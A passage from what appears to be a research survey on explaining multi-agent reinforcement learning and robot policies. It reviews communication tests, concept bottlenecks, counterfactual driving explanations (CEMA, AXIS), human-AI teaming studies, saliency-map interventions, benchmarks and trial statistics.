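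Messages can also affect a robot's actions without being correlated with them. Suppose robot 1 announces which of two aisles it will take. Robot 2 takes the other aisle when it is carrying a shelf and the same aisle when it is empty. If robot 2 carries a shelf half the time, its choice will look unrelated to the message over many trips, even though every message affects it. Changing the message while keeping robot 2's load the same would reveal the effect.

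Switching off the channel is a less reliable test, because a network that has never received an empty message may fail on the unfamiliar input even if the messages contained no useful information. Substituting messages the sender uses in other situations would reduce this problem.

Tests on robots also need to cover a longer period than tests on these games, because a message may barely change a robot's next motor command but send the robot down a different aisle several seconds later. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few alternative messages and tracking their effects over a longer period, which in practice requires a simulator.

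### From symbols to human language

Researchers can show that a message matters without knowing what it means. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), the listening agent keeps an internal representation of its surroundings, which researchers can turn into an image. The image shows what a message leads the listener to expect, such as the end of the left corridor.

Another approach compares symbols with a list of human concepts, such as colours. Lowe and colleagues describe a score for this called context independence. For each concept $c$, it takes the symbol $m^c$ that most strongly indicates that concept and averages

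$$p(m^c\mid c)\,p(c\mid m^c)$$

over all concepts. If an agent always sends one symbol for red and another for blue, the score is 1. If it switches equally between two symbols for red, the score drops to 0.75, although a person could learn both. The score also depends on the list of concepts and doesn't show whether anyone listens.

Agents built on language models can write to each other in ordinary words. Poupart and colleagues suggest using attribution to find which words influenced the receiver's decision. They expect learned symbols to be harder to interpret than words. But messages in words can be incomplete, like a robot's written reasoning.

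### Policies built around named concepts

Researchers can make a network predict named concepts first and then choose an action based on them, instead of interpreting the network once it is finished. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested this in a game of tag where defenders had to keep attackers away from a goal. Each defender predicted the attackers' positions, orientations and strategy, which attacker to pursue, and whether an attacker was close enough to tag.

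In one version, the defender could use only these concepts to choose its action. Another version used fewer concepts but also passed along unnamed information, which a person can't read or correct.

Researchers can change a concept and see how the team responds. When Zabounidis and colleagues made both defenders pursue the same attacker in simulation, the defenders won less often. This is direct evidence that choosing different targets helped the team. Explaining each defender separately would not provide that evidence.

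They also transferred the policies to four small wheeled robots, two on each side, without further training. The version limited to named concepts won only 25% of 20 games. The researchers then supplied correct values for some or all of its concepts:

| Concepts corrected | Games won by the real defenders |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| All | 95% |
| All except position and orientation | 20% |
| Only position and orientation | 80% |

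Most of the fault was in the part of the network that predicts concepts, especially position and orientation. The part that chooses actions still worked well when it received correct concepts. Correcting concepts is useful for diagnosis, but the experiment required corrections at every step, which a person couldn't make for a robot. The version with unnamed information did not improve, because it had no position or orientation concepts to correct.

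The attackers in the game also followed fixed strategies, the defenders chose from a short list of actions, and a motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions. The game therefore didn't test continuous actions or camera images.

Other researchers have used concepts to study cooperation. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that changing concepts can show when a team has learned to coordinate, which features of teammates matter, and whether an agent is leaving the work to others. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses concepts of cooperation to divide credit among agents and lets people change these concepts after training.

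Choosing concepts requires an expert, who may leave out something important. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead let agents learn their own concepts. The method combines all agents' concepts into a summary and trains it to reconstruct the state of the whole game. This summary determines how much weight each concept receives. As described, computing the summary requires every agent's concepts during play as well as training, so robots would have to share them while acting.

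The method performed well in foraging and StarCraft, but the concepts it learns have no names. Sun and colleagues infer each concept's likely meaning by measuring which observations it helps to reconstruct. In one StarCraft battle, a concept they associated with a particular enemy became more active as the team began a counter-attack. Later, one agent's weight on a teammate rose from about 0.50 to 0.54, which they interpret as the agent supporting that teammate's pursuit. This is a small change in one battle, and a weight alone doesn't show that the teammate affected the agent's action. The harder battles also required more than eight concepts, which gives people more to interpret.

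### Internal activity in teams

In the 2025 proposal mentioned earlier, Poupart and colleagues suggest applying sparse autoencoders and similar tools to trained teams. They also suggest using linear probes to find when each agent acquires an ability during training, and editing the agents' internal activity to make them more cooperative or distribute goals better. They call these ideas speculative and report no experiments on them.

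*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders and summaries written by language models to agents playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and strategy. These agents communicate in ordinary language, which gives researchers a way to name the features the autoencoders find. Researchers would not have this aid with robots that exchange numbers.

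A test on robots could use two arms carrying a table. Researchers could record one arm's internal activity when its partner lifts early, then inject the part that seems to represent the partner into a run where the partner lifts on time. If the arm responds as though its partner had lifted early, that activity affects coordination. As with a single robot, researchers would also need to inject unrelated activity as a control and repeat the test with the partner in new positions.

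## Explaining agents whose interests differ, and working with human teammates

The teams discussed so far shared a goal. Drivers at a junction usually don't, because each wants to go first. Each also reacts to what the others do. Suppose a self-driving car merges onto a main road in front of an approaching car. "Because it was faster" is a poor explanation, since merging is faster only if the other driver slows down.

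Say that merging gains 10 points if the other driver yields and costs 50 if both cars have to brake hard. If $p$ is the probability that the driver yields, the expected gain is

$$10p-50(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 5/6. A car that expects 90% of drivers to yield will merge, while a car that expects 60% will wait, even if both see the same traffic. The explanation therefore has to include the car's prediction about the other driver.

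The car could also be following a convention, such as taking turns where two lanes join. Or it could creep forward because the other driver is likely to notice and make room. An engineer could test this last explanation in a simulator by blocking the other driver's view. If the car still creeps forward, being seen probably wasn't the reason.

### Simulating what other drivers might have done

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CEMA, a method that explains one agent's action by simulating alternative futures. The researchers tested it on a driving program that plans by searching through possible manoeuvres. The program was not trained by reinforcement learning, but CEMA needs only a way to simulate every agent's behaviour, which a set of trained policies could provide.

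Their main example shows a merge from the other side. Another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA explains the lane change as follows:

1. Go back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 futures from that moment, each time drawing a destination and route for the other vehicle from the planner's predictions.
3. For each future, record whether the self-driving car changed lanes, its travel time and other reward components, and what the other vehicle did.
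4. Find what distinguishes the futures with a lane change from those without one.
5. Turn the strongest differences into a sentence.

Step 4 produces two kinds of reason. To find the purpose of the lane change, CEMA takes the average of each reward component in futures with a lane change and subtracts its average in futures without one. To find outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from yes-or-no facts, such as "the other vehicle is slower than us". For example, if the self-driving car changed lanes in 54 of the 62 futures where the other vehicle slowed down, but in only 6 of the 38 where the other vehicle didn't, slowing down would rank as a strong cause.

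When asked why the car would change lanes, CEMA answered that this would shorten the journey. In response to follow-up questions, it answered that the other vehicle would be slower, and that the other vehicle would slow down to turn right.

CEMA's comparison of rewards can mislead if the simulated car's choice depends on the traffic. Suppose changing lanes always saves 4 seconds, but the car does it only in heavy traffic, which adds 10 seconds. Futures with a lane change would take 6 seconds longer on average, so changing lanes would wrongly appear to slow the car down. Comparing both choices in the same traffic would avoid this error.

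Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios: the lane change, a junction, a roundabout and a merge in front of a queue. They report that the causes it identified agreed with expert explanations in all four. The experts were the planner's developers, two of whom also worked on CEMA, so the comparison was not independent. CEMA still found the main causes of the lane change when the researchers increased the number of vehicles to 20, which gave it 180 facts to choose from. The researchers wrote each question by hand in a structured format, so they did not test whether CEMA could understand a passenger's own words.

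In a survey, 200 people rated explanations from CEMA alongside the best of those written by 54 other participants. CEMA's explanations scored about as well, and slightly better when the survey did not highlight them. People who had read the explanations also reported more trust in self-driving cars, but the average rose by only 0.11 from about 1.5. Only 5 of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, so it's hard to attribute this increase to CEMA.

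People also seem to prefer explanations that give the purpose of a car's actions. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 382 people to judge human-written explanations of 14 driving scenarios. Participants gave significantly higher ratings to explanations that stated a purpose than to counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better and more trustworthy people found it. In the case of the merging car, people may therefore be satisfied with "to save time" and never ask what the car assumed about the other driver.

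### Letting a language model question the simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses what to simulate, whereas CEMA always runs the same analysis. The model receives a description of the scene and four commands. It can add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves from a chosen time onward, or query what one was doing. It drafts an explanation after each simulation and writes a final one after at most ten rounds.

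To explain a lane change, for example, the model might remove the vehicle that cut in. If the self-driving car then stays in its lane, that vehicle was probably the cause. Language models handle long lists of steering and acceleration values poorly, so AXIS translates them into named manoeuvres such as "change lanes". This gives a short list of actions, like those in games, but someone has to define the manoeuvres or learn them from data.

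The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, which included irrational drivers and hidden vehicles. A sixth language model scored the correctness of the explanations from 1 to 5 against an expert's account, then used the explanations to pick a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. Each pair of figures in the table shows a language model's result without AXIS, then with it.

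| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. AXIS improved goal prediction for four models but made action prediction worse for three. The standard errors were about 10 percentage points, so several of these changes could be due to chance.

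The comparison of correctness scores also favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the round whose explanation the judge had scored highest for correctness and general quality, so they compared the best of several attempts by AXIS with a single attempt by the model alone. No people rated the explanations, although Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human participants. The judge sometimes gave low marks to explanations that left out exact times and distances, details that people might not want.

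### Whose model of the other drivers?

Both methods depend on how well the simulator represents other drivers. When CEMA was tested for this dependence, making the planner's predictions less certain hardly changed the ranking of causes. However, the test only changed the probabilities of routes the planner already considered. It did not include drivers who do something the planner doesn't consider, such as stopping to wave the car in.

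The researchers describe a planner that draws the other vehicles' routes from predictions made before each simulation. The simulated drivers therefore don't change their plans in response to the self-driving car, which makes it hard to explain why the car might creep forward to make someone yield. CEMA also averages acceleration over a stretch of driving. If a car speeds up briefly and then brakes, the acceleration and braking can cancel out, and CEMA would record a constant speed.

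Even a perfect model of real drivers can give the wrong explanation. Suppose the merging car expected 90% of drivers to yield, but only 60% do. Simulating realistic drivers shows that merging was a bad choice, but not why the car made it. An accident investigator would also need a simulation based on the car's own predictions, which explains the choice but would hide the error if used alone.

### Fairness, privacy and several recipients

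A passenger, another driver who had to brake and an insurer may all ask why a self-driving car merged, and they have different interests in the answer. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, argue that explaining a decision in such cases needs a different approach from explaining it to a single user. When a system balances several people's preferences, users may not know what it was trying to achieve. Kraus and colleagues therefore want explanations to increase satisfaction with the decision while taking fairness, envy and privacy into account.

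In one of their examples, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is annoyed that it drops her off first. The system could tell him that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, that sharing saves him $10, or that she teaches at 8 a.m. and would otherwise be late. All three may be true, but the last reveals much more about Alice.

Leaving out the private detail may not be enough to protect it. Kraus and colleagues also describe two teachers who share a classroom and must each teach for four hours. Bob prefers to teach between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Alice prefers 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and cannot teach after 2. The system gives Alice 8 a.m. to noon and Bob noon to 4 p.m.

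Suppose the room is open from 8 to 4, teachers can split their hours, and Bob asks for 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. The system refuses and says only that Alice, the other teacher, is unavailable for some of the remaining hours (8 to 11 and 3 to 4). Bob can see from the timetable that Alice teaches from 8 to 11, so he can work out that she is unavailable from 3 to 4. By making more requests, he could learn her other limits too.

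Explaining why the timetable is fair also reveals preferences. Alice has two hours outside her preferred times and Bob has one. Neither wants the hour from 9 to 10, but one of them has to take it, and giving it to Bob would only reverse the imbalance. Telling Alice this might persuade her that the timetable is reasonable, but it would also reveal which hours Bob dislikes. Saying only that her timetable respects all her fixed limits would protect Bob's privacy but wouldn't answer her question.

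Kraus and colleagues propose training a model to choose the explanation that will satisfy each user most. They assume that every explanation is true, but true statements can still mislead. Telling Bob about the $10 might please him without explaining the order of the stops, and training a system to maximise satisfaction would not reward it for giving a more informative answer. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

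### When an explanation changes the behaviour it describes

An explanation can also give other people a reason to act differently. In CEMA's fourth scenario, the self-driving car merges because another vehicle has stopped to let it in. According to CEMA's answer to a what-if question, the self-driving car would have slowed down and given way if that vehicle had kept going. This is useful to a passenger, but other drivers can also learn from it that they can go first by refusing to stop.

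If enough drivers acted on this, the explanation would no longer predict what the car will do. Suppose the merging car explains that it merged because 90% of drivers yield. Drivers learn that the car backs down when they don't yield, and the share who yield drops to 60%. Merging now has an expected value of −14 points, so the car will stop merging once it learns about the change. The explanation is still true of the original merge.

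Explanations can also help to make themselves true. If self-driving cars announce that they take turns, human drivers may start taking turns as well. Let $f(p)$ be the share of drivers who yield after hearing that the car expects a share $p$ to do so. The stated expectation remains accurate only if

$$f(p)=p .$$

A simulator can check this only if its drivers can receive and respond to the explanation. The tests of CEMA and AXIS did not include such drivers.

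### Explanations in the middle of a shared task

Even teammates who share a goal change their behaviour after hearing an explanation, and understanding it takes time away from the task. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured how explanations helped and hindered a team in the building game Minecraft. A person and a computer-controlled robot had to build a house from 89 parts. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build.

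Paleja and colleagues showed people no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current decision, or the small decision trees that controlled the robot. In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees helped them predict what it would do next.

In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot. The researchers split them by how quickly they had built it alone, which gave 17 "experts" and 13 "novices", although everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with either the trees or no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own decisions.

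Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading its decision trees only distracted them. This is plausible, but they didn't measure where people looked. They also created the two groups after seeing the data and wrote the trees by hand, so the result needs confirmation with a trained policy. The participants' opinions didn't match their performance. Both groups thought the robot with the trees was more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations.

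### What later studies found

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations from a trained policy in Overcooked, a cooking game where players must coordinate in a small kitchen. The policy chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, then moves to complete it. In a pilot study, people found constant updates overwhelming, so the researchers limited messages to one every six seconds. In the main study, 14 people got no messages, 14 got text and 10 got speech.

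People with explanations scored 114 on average and those without scored 125, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most participants were experienced gamers, so the lower average with explanations is consistent with the result for Minecraft experts. The study can't show whether novices benefit, and it was too small to detect moderate effects reliably.

Scores tended to improve faster with explanations, by 9.3 points a session compared with 4.6 without, but this difference wasn't significant either. If the averages cover all four sessions, the trend lines rise from about 100 to 128 with explanations and from about 118 to 132 without. The faster improvement would then reflect a lower starting score, and people with explanations would still have finished slightly behind.

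The clearest result contradicts the positive ratings in the Minecraft study. People who heard speech rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no messages. Fernandes and Sardinha think speech made the agent seem like a partner who would keep its word, but the policy chose a new subtask at every step and often abandoned the one it had announced. One participant in the text group noticed this and began watching the agent's actions instead of reading its messages. Several others in that group didn't notice the messages until later sessions, which might explain why text lowered the ratings less than speech did.

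The players may also have caused some of the cases in which the agent did not do what it had announced. If a person hears that the agent is fetching an onion and leaves that job to it, the state of the kitchen changes, and the policy may choose something else. The study did not separate these cases from changes the policy would have made anyway. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, Wang and co-authors improved coordination in the same game by showing people predictions of the agent's next moves, so predictions may help more than statements about the current subtask.

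In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), thirteen people searched a simulated building for victims, with and without advice from a language model. With advice, they rescued more victims per step but not more in total, and eye tracking showed that their attention shifted towards the chat window. The benefit did not differ significantly between experts and novices, whom the researchers separated by tests of visual attention. However, asking for advice also revealed the victims' health, and this extra information may have helped more than the advice. The language model also told people what to do rather than explaining a teammate's behaviour.

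Explanations look more helpful when people can stop to read them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians became more accurate and consistent with explained AI suggestions, especially when they used the suggestions to check their work, though they took longer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found that people did better on an income-prediction task when they knew how well the AI performed. Describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses also helped them judge when to trust it. In both studies, the AI took no further action while people considered its advice, whereas a robot teammate keeps moving.

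Explaining after the task is one way to avoid the conflict. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes reviewing a finished task with the AI teammate, as human teams do in a debriefing. This would suit people who will work with the same robot again, but it wouldn't help a driver who meets the merging car once and has about a second to decide whether to brake.

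## Testing whether an explanation is correct and useful

Suppose a robot arm carries cups to a shelf. According to one explanation, the arm lowers each cup when its camera detects the shelf's front edge. Researchers could test this explanation in four ways, and it could pass some tests and fail others.

| Test | Question for the arm | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on recorded states | Does a rule based on the edge match the commands in the log? | The rule describes what the arm did in situations it has already met |
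| Closed-loop test | Can the rule control the arm and get the cup onto the shelf? | The rule is good enough to do the task |
| Prediction under intervention | If someone covers the edge, does the arm fail to lower the cup, as the explanation predicts? | The edge affects what the arm does |
| Human performance | Do operators with the explanation spot faults better than operators without it? | The explanation helps those people with that task |

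Agreement with the log is weak evidence that the agent responds to the edge. If the edge and the brackets below it always appear together, a rule based on the brackets will match the log just as well as one based on the edge. Covering only the edge can show which of the two the agent uses.

A closed-loop test catches errors that appear only when a copy takes control, as with the unstable balancing controller and the accurate autoencoder that made the robot fail. It can't test a saliency map or a sentence, because neither can control a robot. A rule may pass the test but do the task differently from the network. An explanation can also help people without being correct, for example if it happens to draw an engineer's attention to the faulty part.

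### Turning saliency claims into experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations by intervention. They first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps of game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

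Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a falsifiable form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a certain situation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then changed the game using Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Moving an object in Toybox produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring part of a frame produces an image the game would never show.

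In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps can highlight a tunnel through the wall, which people often take as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But in one test, the highlight weakened when researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. This undermines the map as evidence, but the test measured only saliency, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels on the left. Recording where it sent the ball would show whether it did.

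In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, so the score did matter. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same however badly the agent played, so the maps did not show how the agent used the score.

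The last hypothesis was that the agent attends to enemies when they come close. Over 1,000 recorded frames, saliency had no consistent relationship with distance across the five enemies. One enemy became more salient as it approached, with a correlation of −0.28. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, that correlation shrank to −0.03, so closeness probably didn't cause the higher saliency.

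Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. They tested agents from one training algorithm on two games, so the results don't show that all saliency maps are misleading.

### What changes on a robot

Toybox can start two runs from exactly the same frame, so any difference between them comes from the researcher's change. But two runs on a physical robot differ even when nobody changes anything. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After a reorganisation of the lab, it failed in all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. An engineer who had covered a shelf edge that day might have wrongly blamed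 the cover.

A physical test therefore has to compare groups of runs. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting positions by laying a saved image over the live camera view, and alternating policies within one session without telling the evaluator which is running. The same approach works for explanations. The shelf edge is left visible in some runs and covered with tape in others. A third group of runs should have the same tape elsewhere on the shelf, in case unfamiliar tape confuses the arm wherever it is placed. The evaluator can see the tape, which could bias their judgment, so a sensor should measure where the cup lands.

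Physical changes also tend to alter more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues call these "fat-hand" interventions. For example, raising the shelf by 5 centimetres also changes the shadows and the posture the arm needs. If covering the edge, repainting it and dimming the light on it all have the predicted effect, a side effect of one of them is less likely to be responsible.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work poorly on agents with memory, because an earlier change can affect later behaviour. Testing a robot like the blind stair climber would require a new run, with the robot's memory cleared, for each change.

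### What changes in a team

Teammates can hide the effect of an intervention by adapting to it. Suppose a warehouse robot finds its shelf by a floor marker, and an engineer covers the marker. The robot gets lost, but a teammate delivers its parcels, so the team delivers almost as many as before. An engineer who measured only the team's deliveries would wrongly conclude that the marker didn't matter to the robot.

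The engineer should therefore record what each robot does as well as the team's result. In a simulator, the engineer can run the test twice, once with the teammate repeating its recorded actions and once with it free to respond. The recorded actions are useful only briefly after the change, because the teammate may soon drive into a robot that wasn't there before.

An explanation can also go out of date if the agent is still learning. Veronese and colleagues suggest tracking how an agent changes during training by measuring the distance between two sets of logical rules. A large distance would be a sign to repeat the intervention test.

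### What the benchmarks cover

By 2020, researchers had standard tests for many practical problems in continuous control, but not for explanations. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) listed nine challenges, including delays, safety limits and explaining policies to operators. It formally defined eight and provided simulated tasks for them, some with walking robots, but left out explainability, which is hard to measure objectively. In 2022, Qing and colleagues still found no consensus on how to measure it, and Milani and colleagues called for shared benchmarks that include human participants.

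*XRL-Bench* (2024) compares attribution methods using five automatic measures and no human participants. Besides the four games described earlier, it includes Breakout and Pong with image inputs. All six games have discrete actions. Two measures set inputs to zero and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. Two others add a little noise to the inputs and record how much the output changes. The fifth checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

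The measures disagree about which method is best. In Lunar Lander, TabularSHAP ranked first of seven methods on both masking measures and fifth on both noise measures, while TabularLIME ranked fifth on masking and first on noise. Masking also has a problem in this game because a tilt and speed of zero mean that the craft is upright and still, not that the readings are missing. The noise measures would work with continuous actions, but the masking measures would need a rule for how close two thrusts must be to count as the same.

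The benchmark's developers also used TabularSHAP to find a fault in a commercial fighting game. A computer-controlled fighter kept attacking twice before a special move, whereas expert players attack once. TabularSHAP attributed this to an input showing that the special move was unavailable. Engineers traced the problem to a bug in the game's interface. After they fixed it, the fighter learned the expert sequence. This is a single case, and the engineers might have found the bug without the explanation.

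Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure this kind of benefit. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. Its score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}},$$

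where the three quantities are the agent's performance after the repair, before it, and without the fault. Suppose the broken agent scores 20 and the fault-free one 100. A repair that reaches 60 earns 0.5. If the language model reaches 50 with no explanation, which earns 0.375, the method gets credit only for the difference of 0.125.

EvalXRL also includes runs in which the language model is told what the fault is, to measure how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair rather than finding the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They have not yet published results, and they accept that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

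EvalXRL's three planned environments are a gridworld, a network of traffic lights, and a data centre whose cooling system has continuous actions. The data centre's faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a controller trained on summer weather but used in winter.

Some tests do include several agents. Veronese and colleagues used one cooperative task and one adversarial task. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) includes StarCraft battles and simulated household tasks, and counts an explanation as effective if a language model can infer the agent's decision from it. An explanation can pass that test by making the decision obvious, even if it gives the wrong reason. None of these benchmarks and tests uses a physical robot. The 2020 suite's adjustable delays and other disturbances could serve as known faults for testing explanations in continuous control, though only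 in simulation.

### How much a few physical trials can show

If a robot succeeds in all of $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 25 trials, the approximation gives 12% and the exact formula gives 11.3%. A robot that fails 11.3% of the time would still complete a set of 25 trials without a failure one time in 20.

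| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Intervals with both a lower and an upper limit are wider. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate. For 10 successes in 10 trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 72%, using a slightly different formula.

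Evidence about explanations has the same limits. When Grant and colleagues injected block-stacking activity into a physical robot, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. With only 26 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, even on the same two tasks and setup.

Comparing two conditions takes more trials. Suppose the arm places the cup correctly in 18 of 20 runs with the shelf edge visible and in 12 of 20 with it covered. If covering the edge made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so this drop of 30 percentage points would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

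These calculations assume that the trials are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this assumption in simulation by drawing a new random starting state for every run. Twenty-five physical runs in one afternoon have the same lighting, operator and calibration, so they show little about how the robot will behave after someone rearranges the lab.

Continuous scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports one study in which a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores took only 18 with continuous ones. For the arm, the score could be the distance between the cup and its target. Adding simulated trials can reduce the number of physical trials by up to a quarter, but only if the simulated and real results are closely correlated. Researchers who want to stop as soon as the answer is clear need a statistical test designed for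 early stopping, because ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the number of trials was fixed beforehand.

Success also needs a precise definition. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them counted this as a failure and a third as a success. Scoring each stage separately also helps locate failures. One pancake-making policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs but flipped the pancake in all 23, so an explanation of its failures should focus on what happened after the flip.

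### What people can do with an explanation

Many user studies ask people how satisfied they are or how well they think they understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should also measure what people can do, such as whether they can predict an agent's next action or goal, or work out what change would make it act differently.

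In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals, such as surviving or losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
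|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video led to nearly twice as many correct answers as the description of the next action, but people rated the two almost equally. People who felt very confident with the description were right only 21% of the time. The most common answer with saliency maps was wrong for every goal.

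The participants were paid crowdworkers who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey and answered only four questions about each kind of explanation. The researchers did not check whether participants were paying attention later in the survey. They compared the results with guessing, not with a group that watched the agent play without an explanation. The results are a good reason to distrust ratings, but they don't show how an experienced robot operator would perform.

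Prediction questions are harder to write for continuous actions than for discrete ones. It is nearly impossible to predict whether a thrust will be 0.63 or 0.62, but choosing between 0.63 and −0.9 may be trivial. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a subset of the possible actions, but the difficulty then depends on which actions are included. Questions about events, such as whether the arm will release the cup before it reaches the shelf, are closer to what an operator needs to know.

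Studies need to measure trust separately for an agent's good and bad decisions. Suppose half of a robot's plans are safe and half are unsafe. Operators approve 60% of each group without explanations and 80% of each group with them. Their trust has risen, but they still judge only half of the plans correctly, and the unsafe plans they approve have risen from 30% to 40% of all plans.

Explanations can help people find faults in an agent. Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Olson and colleagues tested whether people could tell that a Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual game states. A similar study with robots should recruit the technicians who would repair them.

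### A minimal test plan

For a policy that controls the cup-carrying arm, a small but informative test could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim and a prediction that could fail, such as "covering the shelf's front edge will make the cup land at least 5 centimetres further from its target".
2. Check the claim on recorded runs that played no part in producing the explanation. If the explanation is a surrogate policy, also run it in closed loop in a simulator from several hundred random starts.
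3. On the physical arm, choose 20 starting positions and run each with the edge visible, with it covered, and with tape elsewhere. Mix the order and spread the 60 runs over at least two days.
4. Measure the cup's distance from its target, and report every run and the uncertainty in the average difference.
5. Ask technicians to diagnose known faults. Give one group the explanation and another only the video and logs, and tell a third group what the fault is. Record their accuracy separately from their confidence.

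A test with twenty starting positions can detect only a fairly large effect, so a null result would not rule out a smaller effect of the edge on the arm's behavior.

For a team, suppose the claim is that one warehouse robot chooses its aisle because of a message from another:

1. Save at least 100 situations in a simulator, and predict which aisle the receiver will take if the message changes.
2. Replace each message with one that the sender uses in other situations. Run each case once with the sender repeating its recorded movements and once with both robots free to respond.
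3. Record the receiver's route, the team's deliveries and how often the robots block each other.
4. Repeat the test with partners from a separate training run, and after any further training.
5. Confirm the main result on the physical robots from about 20 matched starts, alternating original and replaced messages.
6. Have supervisors manage the team through a known communication fault, some with the explanation and some without, and compare the number of deliveries and blockages.
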